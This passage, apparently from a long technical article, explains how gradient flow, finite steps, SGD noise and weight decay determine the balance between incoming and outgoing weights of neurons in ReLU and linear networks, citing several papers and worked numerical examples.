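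Du and colleagues say that the usual initialisation rules produce small imbalances. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) assumes an exactly balanced start, partly for simplicity, and cites Azulay and colleagues' observation that Xavier initialisation is approximately balanced. The Xavier rule gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by its layer's total number of inputs and outputs. How balanced the weights are depends on the layer widths. If all layers are equally wide, a neuron's incoming and outgoing squared norms are both about 1. In a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, the incoming squared norm is about 1.77 and the outgoing one about 0.18, so the typical imbalance is 1.59.

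But an imbalance that isn't small can still be predictable. With Gaussian weights, the imbalances in this network have a standard deviation of only about 0.12. If an observer knows that p = 10 for a neuron at the end of training, treating the neuron as balanced underestimates ‖w‖ by about 4%, while using c = 1.59 leaves a typical error of about 0.3%. Even for a neuron with p = 0.5, using c = 1.59 leaves a typical error of only about 3%. Under exact gradient flow, the scale of a ReLU neuron is therefore practically identifiable whenever the initialisation rule makes its imbalance predictable, and small initial weights are the simplest way to achieve that.

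### Are there any other conservation laws?

Other conserved quantities would give more information about the weights. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, worked out how many there can be. They define a conservation law as a function of the weights that stays constant under gradient flow for every dataset and every starting point. Squaring a law gives another law but no new information, so they count only independent laws, whose gradients are linearly independent at every setting of the weights.

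Counting the known laws can overstate how many are independent. In a linear network with one input, four hidden neurons and one output, the symmetric matrix C has ten distinct entries, each giving a law, but the network has only eight weights. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the laws listed for such wide networks cannot all be independent. Marcotte and colleagues' formula gives seven independent laws for this network.

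To rule out further laws, they consider all the directions in which some dataset could push the weights. A conserved function can't change in any of these directions. It also can't change along any route that combines them, and such routes can lead to new places. A car can't move sideways, for instance, but a driver can shift it sideways into a parking space by alternately steering and driving forwards and backwards. Similarly, following one push, then another, then reversing the first and then the second can leave the weights slightly displaced in a new direction. Mathematicians compute this direction with an operation called the Lie bracket. Adding all such directions to the original ones, and repeating until nothing new appears, gives the directions of what they call the generated Lie algebra. Wherever the number of independent directions is locally constant,

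number of independent laws = number of weights − number of independent directions.

In the one-neuron network, gradient flow moves (w, a) along the direction (a, w) or its opposite, whatever the dataset. Because there are two weights and only one such direction at each point, gradient flow conserves one quantity, the imbalance.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases, m inputs, r hidden neurons and n outputs has (m + n)r weights. Each neuron affects the output through the products of its incoming and outgoing weights, which have m + n − 1 degrees of freedom because rescaling leaves them unchanged. The data can therefore push the weights in (m + n − 1)r independent directions. Marcotte and colleagues show that the brackets add no further directions, so there are exactly r conservation laws, which are the r imbalances. The result assumes that every neuron has nonzero incoming and outgoing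 weights and that no two neurons have the same boundary.

In a linear network, the brackets do add directions. With two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, there are eight weights, and the data can push them in four independent directions, one for each entry of the product W₂W₁. The brackets add a fifth direction, leaving three conservation laws, which are the three distinct entries of C. More generally, Marcotte and colleagues prove that C contains all the conservation laws of a two-layer linear network whose stacked weight matrices have full rank.

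The proof covers the squared loss and, for networks with one output, the logistic loss. It doesn't cover cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers with several classes, which has an extra conservation law. The derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the outputs add up to zero, so the sum of the outgoing weights of each neuron in the last hidden layer never changes. Adding the same number to every output changes the outputs but not the predicted probabilities, so this law comes from a symmetry of the loss rather than of the function.

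For deeper networks, the 2023 paper had only numerical checks on small examples, which found no new laws. In the 2025 paper, Marcotte and colleagues proved that the imbalances are the only laws for ReLU networks of any depth, assuming that data can independently change the products of weights along different paths from input to output. If some neurons are active for every possible input, data can't change the products along the paths through them independently, and additional laws can hold in that part of weight space. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found such local laws. As long as a group of neurons is active for every possible input, the group obeys the matrix law for linear layers, with the biases counted among the incoming weights.

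### Symmetries that give no law

Gradient flow can have fewer conservation laws than continuous symmetries. For example, the linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs has four independent continuous symmetries, one for each entry of G, but only three conservation laws. This differs from physics, where, roughly, every continuous symmetry of a system comes with a conserved quantity by Noether's theorem.

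Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, explain why some symmetries do not directly give a conservation law. A continuous symmetry assigns to each setting of the weights a direction in which they can move without changing the loss. If these directions are the gradient of some function, that function stays constant under gradient flow, so the symmetry directly gives a conservation law. For the one-neuron network, rescaling moves (w, a) in the direction (w, −a), which is the gradient of ½(w² − a²). The missing law in the linear network belongs to rotations of the hidden layer. In the plane, the directions of a rotation point around circles, so they cannot be the gradient of a function, which would have to increase all the way around a circle and still return to its starting value. Conversely, every conservation law gives a symmetry, at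 least for small movements of the weights.

For linear networks, the conservation laws therefore don't single out one set of weights among those that compute the same function. For example, in the network that copies two inputs to two outputs, C stays zero if the first layer rotates the hidden activity (x₁, x₂) by 45 degrees and the second layer rotates it back.

If the training recipe draws the initial weights independently from a Gaussian distribution with one variance per layer, rotating the initial hidden layer gives equally likely initial weights. Gradient flow from the rotated start follows the rotated path, so every rotation of the final weights is as likely as any other. Hidden layers without a nonlinearity are therefore not practically identifiable up to relabelling of neurons, even with perfect gradient flow.

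For a related reason, hidden boundaries in ReLU networks give no conservation law. Suppose a neuron y = ReLU(wx + b) feeds a second neuron, ReLU(vy + c), which hides the first neuron's boundary. The boundary can slide without changing the network's function if b rises by t and c falls by vt. Under gradient flow, this symmetry makes b change v times as fast as c. If v were constant, b − vc would be conserved. But training changes v too, so b − vc changes at the rate −c·dv/dt. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that no other function has the gradient needed for a conservation law, because its mixed second derivatives would disagree. The final position of a hidden boundary can therefore depend on the path training took, including the data, and not just on a number fixed at the start.

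### Can a single rule describe the choice?

In linear regression, gradient flow ends at the solution nearest to the initial weights. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, asked whether ReLU networks follow a similar rule. They looked for a regularisation function R of the weights, independent of the data, such that whenever gradient flow fits the data perfectly, it ends at weights with the smallest R among all perfect fits.

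The first example is a single neuron ReLU(w·x) with no outgoing weight to train, starting from w = 0. The dataset has three inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. The weights (5, −1, s) fit it perfectly for every s ≤ 0 and every γ ≥ 0. Gradient flow ends at s = 0 if γ = 0, near s = −0.04 if γ = 1, and near s = −0.21 if γ = 5. While the neuron is active on the third input, the flow pushes the third weight down. Once the neuron switches off there, that weight stops changing, at a value that depends on γ.

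A regularisation function R would have to give all these endpoints the same minimal value. Vardi and Shamir extend this equality to other weights by rotating and rescaling the data, and find that R must be constant except possibly at zero, so it cannot predict where training ends. The ordinary norm is still a rough guide, because the final weights have at most twice the norm of the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly.

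Vardi and Shamir then added a trainable outgoing weight v, giving the network v·ReLU(w·x), and started it at w = 0 with a tiny positive v. Because of the conservation law, training ends close to balance, where v = ‖w‖, so R can at least favour balanced weights over unbalanced ones. They prove that R must be constant on the set of nonzero balanced weights, so it can't favour some of these over others. The proof relies on an assumption about how gradient flow behaves on two of the datasets as the initial v shrinks to zero. They didn't prove this assumption, but supported it with simulations using a step size of 0.00001 and initial values of v from 1 down to 0.00001.

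The result covers all perfect fits of the data, so it mostly concerns the choice between different functions. That choice depends on the data in a way that no fixed function of the weights can express. The choice within a rescaling orbit is much simpler, because once the function is known, the imbalance fixes the neuron's scale and the data have no further influence on it.

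## Do finite steps and gradient noise change the choice?

Real training takes steps of finite size, so it does not keep a neuron's imbalance exactly constant. In the one-neuron example, the change has a simple formula. Let r = wa − 6 be the residual, the amount by which the output at x = 1 exceeds the target. One step of gradient descent on the loss ½(wa − 6)² turns w and a into

w′ = w − ηra and a′ = a − ηrw.

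When we square both and subtract, the terms of order η cancel, leaving

w′² − a′² = (1 − η²r²)(w² − a²).

Each step therefore multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²r². *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) builds a theory of large-step gradient descent on this identity.

Suppose training starts at (2, 0.1) with η = 0.1. The residual is −5.8, so the first step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − 0.58² = 0.66, reducing it from 3.99 to about 2.65. This step moves the weights to (2.058, 1.26). The next two steps reduce the imbalance to 2.34 and then 2.31. By then the residual is 0.065, and another step changes the imbalance by about 0.004%. Training ends at (2.70, 2.23), whereas gradient flow from the same start ends at (2.88, 2.08).

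Once the neuron fits the target, the residual r is zero and the factor is 1, so any remaining imbalance is permanent. Smaller steps leave more imbalance because each step removes an amount proportional to η², while the number of steps needed to fit the target grows like 1/η. The total reduction is therefore roughly proportional to η. With η = 0.01, the imbalance in the example ends at about 3.87.

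A similar identity holds for any ReLU neuron in a larger network. Let g_w and g_a be the gradients of the loss with respect to the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The terms of order η cancel again, because rescaling symmetry makes w·g_w equal to a·g_a, and the change in the imbalance after one step is exactly

η²(‖g_w‖² − ‖g_a‖²).

Of the incoming and outgoing weights, the set with the larger gradient grows relative to the other. In the one-neuron example, g_w = ra and g_a = rw, so the smaller weight always has the larger gradient and the imbalance shrinks, unless the step is so large that it overshoots.

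When a neuron has several incoming weights, a step can also create imbalance. Suppose a balanced neuron with incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1 is trained on the single input (1, 2). The squared gradients are 5r² for the incoming weights and r² for the outgoing weight, so one step raises the imbalance from 0 to 4η²r². Hofmann finds both effects in a linear model with a vector of incoming weights, where one term shrinks the imbalance and another increases it whenever the weight vector and the residual vector point in different directions.

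### Steps large enough to oscillate

Near a perfect fit, each step multiplies the residual in the one-neuron example by about 1 − η(w² + a²). If η(w² + a²) exceeds 2, this factor is below −1, so the residual changes sign and grows at every step. Researchers call this threshold the edge of stability. With η = 0.15, weights that fit perfectly are stable only if w² + a² is below 13.33, which on the curve wa = 6 means an imbalance of less than about 5.8 in either direction. Gradient descent can't settle at more unbalanced weights, even though they also fit the target perfectly.

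The table follows a run with η = 0.15 from (4, 1.6), which nearly fits the target but lies well outside the stable range.

| Step | Output at x = 1 | Residual | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.40 | 0.40 | 13.44 |
| 2 | 7.14 | 1.14 | 13.25 |
| 4 | 8.88 | 2.88 | 11.73 |
| 5 | 1.35 | −4.65 | 9.55 |
| 6 | 8.93 | 2.93 | 4.90 |
| 8 | 6.55 | 0.55 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 6.39 | 0.39 | 2.84 |
| Limit | 6.00 | 0.00 | 2.80 |

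The oscillation grows because the weights are too unbalanced to be stable. The large residuals then reduce the imbalance until the weights are back in the stable range, and the oscillation dies out. The run ends at about (2.75, 2.18), whereas gradient flow would have ended at (3.97, 1.51). Hofmann calls such a burst self-extinguishing and derives an approximate formula for where it ends if it starts close to the edge. In this example, the formula implies that for η between about 0.107 and 0.167, every burst ends before the weights are exactly balanced.

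If η is above 1/6, no weights on the curve are stable, because w² + a² is at least 12 there. The neuron doesn't necessarily diverge, though. For η up to about 0.206, Hofmann's results give a stable cycle in which the output alternates between two values, which are 4.19 and 7.36 when η = 0.18. The residual never reaches zero, so the weights keep getting closer to balance. Near the cycle, every two steps remove 16% of the remaining imbalance, which leaves about 1% after 50 steps. If the step size then falls, the neuron can settle at the target with its weights almost exactly balanced.

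Still larger steps, above η ≈ 0.266, can make the incoming weight of a balanced ReLU neuron negative. The neuron then has zero gradient and stays off permanently.

Large steps also balance weights in models that use matrices in place of single weights. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proved that when gradient descent trains a product of two matrices with large steps, the two factors end with similar magnitudes even if they start far apart. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) showed that in deep linear networks, the gap between layers decays to zero while the loss oscillates.

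Some parts of a network can oscillate while others converge. If each layer of a two-layer linear network starts aligned with the singular directions of the target matrix, each direction behaves like a separate one-neuron problem. Hofmann shows that a direction with singular value s then crosses the edge at step size η = 1/s. With singular values 6 and 2 and η = 0.18, the stronger direction keeps oscillating and becomes balanced, while the weaker one converges and keeps its remaining imbalance. So a large step size can determine the scale of some parts of a network and leave others dependent on the initial weights.

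### Drift in a ResNet and a transformer

SGD obeys the same one-step identity, with the gradient of the current batch in place of the full gradient. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove a bound on the resulting drift for any quantity h that gradient flow conserves. If η₁, …, η_k are the step sizes, the expected size of the total change in h after k steps is at most

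½ C_h C_L (η₁² + … + η_k²).

Here C_h bounds the second derivatives of h, and C_L bounds the expected squared length of the batch gradient. For an imbalance, C_h is 2. The drift per step is of order η², so with a constant step size the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. The bound relies on a finite C_L, but nothing guarantees that the gradients of a deep network stay bounded.

Marcotte and colleagues measured the drift in ResNet-18, an image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using SGD without momentum or weight decay. They tracked the difference between the squared norms of two consecutive convolutional layers in the first block, training ten networks for 50 steps at each step size from 0.001 to 0.005. The drift grew with the square of the step size, as predicted, so it was about 25 times as large at 0.005 as at 0.001.

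They repeated the experiment on a transformer that classifies film reviews. For the first attention head they tracked the matrix QQᵀ − KKᵀ, where Q is the head's query matrix and K is its key matrix. Gradient flow conserves this matrix. The drift again scaled with η², whether or not the head used masking, which stops it from drawing on certain positions in the text. Quantities that gradient flow doesn't conserve change in proportion to η instead.

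These runs confirm how the drift depends on the step size, but they were very short. Image classifiers typically train for tens of thousands of steps, often starting with a step size near 0.1. If the gradients were equally large, the drift per step at 0.1 would be 400 times the drift at 0.005. A quantity that barely moves in 50 small steps may therefore have changed completely by the end of training. The bound also doesn't give the drift's direction, so we can't use it to determine whether the drift makes the final weights more or less predictable.

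### The direction of the noise

To find the direction, we can write the conserved quantity as C = θᵀAθ, where θ contains all the weights and A is a symmetric matrix. For the imbalance of one neuron, A is diagonal, with entries 1 for the incoming weights, −1 for the outgoing weights and 0 for all others. A small rescaling moves the weights in the direction Aθ without changing the loss on any example, so every batch gradient g satisfies gᵀAθ = 0. After the step θ′ = θ − ηg, we have

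C′ = C − 2ηgᵀAθ + η²gᵀAg = C + η²gᵀAg.

The batch gradient is the full gradient ∇L plus a random error. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and each batch contains B independently drawn examples, the error has covariance Σ/B. Averaging over batches gives

expected change in C = η²(∇LᵀA∇L + Tr(ΣA)/B).

The first term comes from the finite step alone and is zero when the full gradient is zero. The second term comes from the gradient noise and can remain nonzero at a minimum of the loss, because the gradients of individual examples can average to zero there without each being zero.

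Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that this drift has one resting point on each orbit. The argument is easiest to follow for a single neuron. Let P and Q be the expected squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing gradients. If we multiply its incoming weights by s and divide its outgoing weights by s, the incoming gradient shrinks by the factor s and the outgoing gradient grows by it. The expected change in the imbalance becomes

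η²(P/s² − Qs²).

As s increases, the drift in the imbalance falls steadily from positive to negative and is zero only at s⁴ = P/Q. Because the imbalance itself increases with s, the drift always moves s towards this value. Ziyin and colleagues call this point a noise equilibrium. There, the incoming and outgoing gradients have equal expected squared lengths.

The sum P/s² + Qs² is also smallest there, so SGD drifts towards the point on the orbit with the smallest expected squared gradient. Weight decay instead pulls towards the smallest weights.

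The equilibrium can lie infinitely far away. Networks with normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, often contain groups of weights that can all grow by a common factor without changing the output. For such a group, A is the identity matrix and C is the squared norm of the weights. Every nonzero gradient then increases C, so the norm keeps growing without weight decay. In Ziyin and colleagues' experiments on two small networks of this type, the norm rose steadily under SGD and stayed the same under gradient descent.

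A finite equilibrium can also move during training, because P and Q depend on the function, the data and the other neurons. Ziyin and colleagues prove that C approaches a moving equilibrium under assumptions about how the equilibrium moves and the size of the noise. They do not prove that all the weights of a general network converge.

### Equal gradients without equal norms

The data determine whether the noise equilibrium is balanced in the ordinary sense. Suppose the target in the one-neuron example is 6 plus a fresh random error at each step. Both gradients contain the same residual, one multiplied by a and the other by w, so their expected squares are equal only if w and a are equal in size. In this case SGD leads to the minimum-norm representative.

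Suppose the neuron has 100 independent inputs with equal variance and fits the target except for random errors that don't depend on the inputs. The gradient for the incoming weights w is the residual times a times the input vector, so its expected squared length is proportional to 100a². The expected square of the gradient for the outgoing weight a is proportional to ‖w‖², with the same constant. The equilibrium is therefore at ‖w‖² = 100a², where the sum of squared weights is about five times its minimum on the orbit. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, this holds for a linear neuron and also for a ReLU neuron without bias, since being inactive half of the time halves both expected squares.

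Ziyin and colleagues derive the general condition for a two-layer linear network with output W₂W₁x. Suppose the network has learned the best linear map, and the remaining label errors are independent of the inputs. Let Σ_x be the matrix of average products of the inputs, let Σ_ε be the covariance matrix of the label errors, and divide each by its trace. Without weight decay, the noise equilibrium satisfies

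W₁Σ_xW₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀΣ_εW₂.

The left side describes how strongly the hidden neurons respond and how their responses are correlated, and the right side describes the error signals that reach them from the output. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the same is true of the label errors, the condition becomes W₁W₁ᵀ/d_x = W₂ᵀW₂/d_y, where d_x and d_y are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The layers then have equal norms only if d_x = d_y.

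One example is a network that copies 100 inputs to 100 outputs, with equal noise on every output. Half of the inputs have variance 0.2 and the other half 1.8. The squared norms of the layers are about 149 and 89 at the noise equilibrium, whereas both are 100 at the minimum-norm weights. In the hidden layer, the variance from the high-variance inputs is nine times that from the others at the minimum-norm weights, but only three times at the noise equilibrium. A researcher who assumed the minimum-norm weights would therefore get the hidden geometry wrong, even if they knew the function perfectly.

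Ziyin and colleagues trained networks on this copying task with different pairs of input variances. Networks trained with SGD ended with equal layer norms only when all inputs had the same variance, while those trained with gradient descent and weight decay always did. The SGD results closely matched the predicted equilibrium, and adding a weight decay of 0.0001 hardly changed them.

In another experiment, they trained a linear network with 30 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and 30 outputs to copy its inputs, with noise added to the targets. By the end of SGD training, the matrices on the two sides of the condition nearly matched entry by entry. When they varied the label noise and kept the starting weights fixed, SGD ended where the theory predicted. Gradient descent ended more than an order of magnitude away from the SGD solutions.

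SGD does not always end at flatter weights, where the loss curves less sharply. In this linear model, the noise equilibrium has the smallest total curvature among weights computing the same function if the noise is equally strong on every output, but if the noise is unequal, others of these weights can have smaller total curvature.

### The same representation in different networks

In linear networks, the noise equilibrium can make the hidden geometry independent of the initial weights. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) use this in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* to explain how networks with different architectures could learn the same representation. The title refers to a hypothesis by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) that large models trained on different data come to represent the world similarly.

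Their model is an embedded deep linear network,

f(x) = M_out W_D ⋯ W₁ M_in x.

Training changes the D matrices in the middle, while M_in and M_out stay fixed and stand in for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in their fixed matrices, depth, width and initial weights. They may also receive the same data in different coordinates, related by an invertible transformation. The targets are a linear function of the data plus noise that is independent of the inputs and present in every output direction.

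Every hidden layer in one network then has the same RSM as every hidden layer in the other, up to a constant factor. The hidden responses themselves agree up to rotation and scaling. The theorem applies only if every trained layer is at least as wide as the rank of the target map.

The proof replaces SGD with an approximation in which training minimises the ordinary loss plus a small multiple of the expected squared gradient. As the step size tends to zero, this selects the weights with the smallest expected squared gradient among those that fit the data best. The remaining argument has three parts:

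1. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring layers changes the gradients but not the function. At the minimum, the gradients of the two layers must balance, as in the single-neuron case.
2. Because the label noise is independent of the inputs, this balance means that the average products of the hidden responses are proportional to the average products of the error signals at the same layer.
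3. Measure the inputs and outputs in units that make the input variation and the label noise equal in all directions. The map from the inputs to the hidden layer and the map from there to the outputs must now have matching strengths in every direction, and their product is the same for every network. This determines the hidden layer up to rotation and scale.

In one example, a four-layer linear network must output two numbers, x₁ and x₂, but receives the first multiplied by 16. The two numbers are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the label noise is equally strong on both outputs. At the noise equilibrium, the first layer removes the whole factor of 16, so every hidden layer represents (x₁, x₂) up to rotation and scale, as it would in a network that received the original numbers. With a little weight decay and no effect from noise, each layer would instead halve the first number, giving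 hidden activities (8x₁, x₂), (4x₁, x₂) and (2x₁, x₂). These layers would differ from one another and from those of the network that received the original numbers.

Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions that break the result, including weight decay. Gradient flow breaks it because it preserves the initial imbalances. Training that gets stuck at a saddle point, where the network has learned only part of the target map, also breaks it. The two networks also need the same underlying data. If each sees features that the other lacks, and the targets depend on those features, their representations can differ.

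The result holds when the inputs are transformed, but not when the targets are. In the example, multiplying the first target and its noise by 4 changes the hidden representation from (x₁, x₂) to (4x₁, x₂), up to rotation and scale. The result can also fail because of the edge of stability: the loss can curve so sharply around the weights with the smallest expected squared gradient that SGD can't remain near them with its actual step size. The result also requires the prediction errors to be independent of the inputs, which is often false if the true relation is nonlinear and the network can only approximate it.

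The theorem describes the minimisers of an approximate loss and does not prove that SGD reaches them. The rotation of each hidden layer remains undetermined, as it does under gradient flow, because rotating a layer doesn't change the lengths of the gradients. Even at a perfect noise equilibrium, an observer could therefore work out the RSM of a linear network but not its individual weights.

Real models are far from this ideal. Ziyin and Chuang cite a similarity of about 0.2 between existing models, on a scale where proportional RSMs score 1.

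### How long the noise takes

Noise changes the imbalance much more slowly than training reduces the loss. In the one-neuron example with η = 0.01 and random label errors of standard deviation 1, the average residual halves every five or six steps near the target. Under Hofmann's formula for noisy targets, the imbalance shrinks at the rate η²/(1 − 6η) per step, so halving it takes about 6,500 steps. If each step averages the errors of 100 examples, the noise variance falls by a factor of 100 and the halving time rises to about 650,000 steps.

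Cutting the step size η to 0.001 makes fitting the target about ten times slower and balancing about a hundred times slower. The outcome therefore depends on whether we let the step size shrink or the training time grow first. For a fixed amount of training, measured as the step size times the number of steps, SGD approaches gradient flow as η tends to zero, and the imbalance stays at its initial value. If training lasts long enough at each step size, the noise can bring the weights to equilibrium, however small η is. Ziyin and Chuang rely on this second limit.

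Practical schedules usually reduce the step size during training. If it is proportional to 1/k at step k, the sum of the squared step sizes stays finite, and so does Marcotte and colleagues' bound on the total drift. The weights may then stop drifting before they reach the equilibrium.

The noise also disappears if the network fits every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. The imbalance therefore stops changing, whatever its value. Fresh random errors in the labels prevent an exact fit, so balancing continues indefinitely in Hofmann's noisy model. Ziyin and colleagues consider exact fits irrelevant to large language models, because the available text far exceeds the size of the models. Exact fits matter more for small datasets, which a large network can often fit completely.

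### Beyond linear networks

The single-neuron argument applies exactly to ReLU networks because it uses only rescaling symmetry. The matrix condition does not carry over in the same way, because it relies on being able to mix hidden neurons, which a generic ReLU layer does not allow. In such a layer, the noise equilibrium equates two gradient lengths for each neuron but puts no condition on pairs of neurons. If the function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling, these per-neuron conditions are enough to fix the scales.

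Ziyin and colleagues tested the matrix condition on nonlinear networks anyway. They trained two-layer tanh networks for 10,000 steps to copy 40 inputs, with five times as much noise variance on one output as on the others. Plots of the two matrices in the condition looked alike after SGD but not after gradient descent. The plots also looked alike after SGD in networks with ReLU and two related activation functions.

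The resemblance suggests that linear theory partly describes the hidden-layer geometry of nonlinear networks. It is weaker evidence about the choice between equivalent weights, because tanh networks lack rescaling symmetry and the comparison therefore mixes a choice between functions with a choice between weights that compute the same function. A direct test would hold the function of a ReLU network fixed and compare each neuron's incoming and outgoing gradients.

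Deep linear networks give a clearer result. Ziyin and colleagues trained several without weight decay on images of handwritten digits. All the layers between the first and the last ended with the same norm, whether they had started with equal norms or random ones. This agrees with the predicted equilibrium, at which these middle layers only rotate their input and scale it uniformly.

For a ReLU network trained by SGD without weight decay, how well an observer can infer a neuron's scale depends on how far the noise has moved that scale. If training is short and the steps are small, the initial imbalance still applies, and the observer can often predict it from the initialisation rule. If training is long and noisy enough to reach equilibrium, the observer can compute the scale from the function, the data and the noise. In between, the observer has to add up the expected drift using gradients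 from every stage of training.

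## Which weights does weight decay choose?

Weight decay pulls each neuron towards the point on its rescaling orbit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This steadily removes imbalance, whether it came from the initial weights or from later gradient noise, so an observer needs a shorter record of training to infer the neuron's scale.

To find that point, take a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights a. Rescaling by s turns its sum of squared weights into s²‖w‖² + ‖a‖²/s², and completing the square gives

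s²‖w‖² + ‖a‖²/s² = (s‖w‖ − ‖a‖/s)² + 2‖w‖‖a‖.

The last term doesn't depend on s. The squared term is zero only at s² = ‖a‖/‖w‖, where the incoming and outgoing norms both equal √(‖w‖‖a‖). So the minimum-norm representative is unique and balanced, and its sum of squares is 2‖w‖‖a‖. On the curve wa = 6 this minimum is 12, and the sum at any other point exceeds it by (w − a)². The sums for (1, 6), (2, 3) and (√6, √6) are 12 + 25 = 37, 12 + 1 = 13 and 12.

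Terin notes that this rescaling requires both norms to be nonzero. If a = 0 and w ≠ 0, the sum of squares approaches zero as s shrinks but never reaches it. The weights (0, 0) compute the same function with a smaller norm, but they lie outside the orbit.

In a deep network, balancing one neuron can unbalance its neighbours, so we have to choose all the factors together. The convexity argument used earlier for the imbalances shows that an orbit has at most one minimum-norm point. Such a point exists if every hidden neuron lies on a path of nonzero weights from an input or bias to an output. Every imbalance is zero at that point.

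### How quickly decay balances a neuron

Under gradient flow with weight decay, each weight has an extra rate of change of −λ times its value. The loss still contributes equally to the growth of ‖w‖² and ‖a‖², so its effect on the imbalance c = ‖w‖² − ‖a‖² cancels as before. Only the decay remains:

dc/dt = −2λc, and therefore c(t) = c(0)e^(−2λt).

One step of gradient descent covers a time η, so the imbalance halves every ln 2/(2ηλ) steps. This is about 6,900 steps for η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, which are typical values for image classifiers. Momentum is a common addition to SGD that accumulates past gradients. In the model of Kunin and colleagues, a momentum coefficient of 0.9 makes both learning and decay about ten times as fast, so the imbalance halves about every 690 steps.

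The table shows gradient flow with λ = 0.0005 in the one-neuron example, starting from (2, 0.1). The flow fits the target in much less than one half-life (693 units of time), then moves slowly along the curve wa ≈ 6.

| Half-lives elapsed | Imbalance | Weights (w, a) | w² + a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (just after fitting) | 3.99 | (2.88, 2.08) | 12.65 |
| 1 | 2.00 | (2.66, 2.26) | 12.16 |
| 2 | 1.00 | (2.55, 2.35) | 12.04 |
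| 4 | 0.25 | (2.48, 2.42) | 12.00 |

The sum of squares gets close to its minimum before the weights are close to balanced. After two half-lives, the sum is only 0.3% above the minimum, but w is still 9% larger than a. A total norm close to the minimum is therefore weak evidence that individual neurons are balanced.

Marcotte and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under a mild condition on the loss, every quantity that gradient flow conserves also stays constant under weight decay if it is computed from the weights multiplied by e^(λt). For linear layers, this means the whole matrix C = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ shrinks as e^(−2λt). They also note that these quantities are zero at an optimum of the penalised loss. More generally, gradient flow with decay can stop only at balanced weights, because any remaining imbalance would still be shrinking.

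With finite steps, the imbalance after one step is exactly

(1 − ηλ)²c + η²(‖g_w‖² − ‖g_a‖²),

where g_w and g_a are the gradients of the loss without the penalty. Decay shrinks all existing imbalance, including whatever earlier gradients added. An observer therefore needs the gradients only from the last several half-lives of training, provided that the run is long enough to contain them.

### Measurements in an image classifier

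Kunin and colleagues derived a continuous version of this formula and tested it on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. They trained the network on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs, using SGD with a step size of 0.1 and batches of 256 images. Each run made 100 passes through the data, or about 39,000 steps, and they varied the strength of weight decay between runs.

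In a version of the network without normalisation layers, the formula almost perfectly matched the measured imbalances of channels (the convolutional equivalent of neurons) between the fourth and fifth convolutional layers. With sufficiently strong decay, the imbalances fell exponentially to zero. With weaker decay, differences between the incoming and outgoing gradients made the imbalances change irregularly.

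However, Kunin and colleagues calculated the gradient term using gradients from training, so the close match doesn't mean they could have predicted the imbalances in advance. Only the decay of the initial imbalance is predictable from the start. Over 39,000 steps, λ = 0.0005 would leave 2% of it, but λ = 0.0001 would leave 46%. Training with weight decay can therefore end long before the decay has balanced the neurons.

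Under cross-entropy loss, gradient flow conserves the sum of the outgoing weights of each neuron in the last hidden layer. This sum is easier to predict because gradients leave it unchanged even with finite steps and noisy batches, so decay multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at every step, whatever the data. The measured sums declined smoothly and exponentially, as expected. When Kunin and colleagues raised the momentum coefficient to 0.99 with λ = 0.005, the sums oscillated, as their theory for momentum predicted.

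### Decay also changes the function

So far we have treated weight decay as a choice between weights that compute the same function, but it also affects which function the network learns. In the one-neuron example, the penalised loss is

½(wa − 6)² + (λ/2)(w² + a²).

For a given positive product z = wa, the penalty is smallest when the weights are balanced, where it equals λz. The sum ½(z − 6)² + λz is then smallest at z = 6 − λ. With λ = 0.0005, the optimal output at x = 1 is 5.9995, and both weights are √5.9995.

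The effect can be much larger for neurons that contribute little. If the target were 0.05 and λ were 0.1, the optimal product would be zero, and so would both weights. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) proves more generally that, for any loss with rescaling symmetry and any nonzero setting of the paired weights, sufficiently strong decay makes the penalised loss lower at zero than at that setting.

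Terin proposes a different penalty, which is zero when the weights are balanced, whatever their size. Rescaling can balance any neuron with nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, so it can bring this penalty to zero without changing the network's function. Ordinary weight decay, by contrast, always trades some accuracy on the training data for smaller weights.

This trade-off disappears as λ tends to zero. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, prove for networks with one hidden layer that the weights minimising the penalised loss then approach the smallest-norm weights among those with the lowest unpenalised loss. Let θ_λ minimise the penalised loss, and let θ* be the smallest-norm weights that minimise the unpenalised loss. The penalised loss of θ_λ is no higher than that of θ*, and its unpenalised loss is no lower, so its norm can't be larger.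 This keeps θ_λ in a bounded region as λ tends to zero. Any limit point has the lowest possible unpenalised loss and a norm no larger than that of θ*, so it is also a smallest-norm solution.

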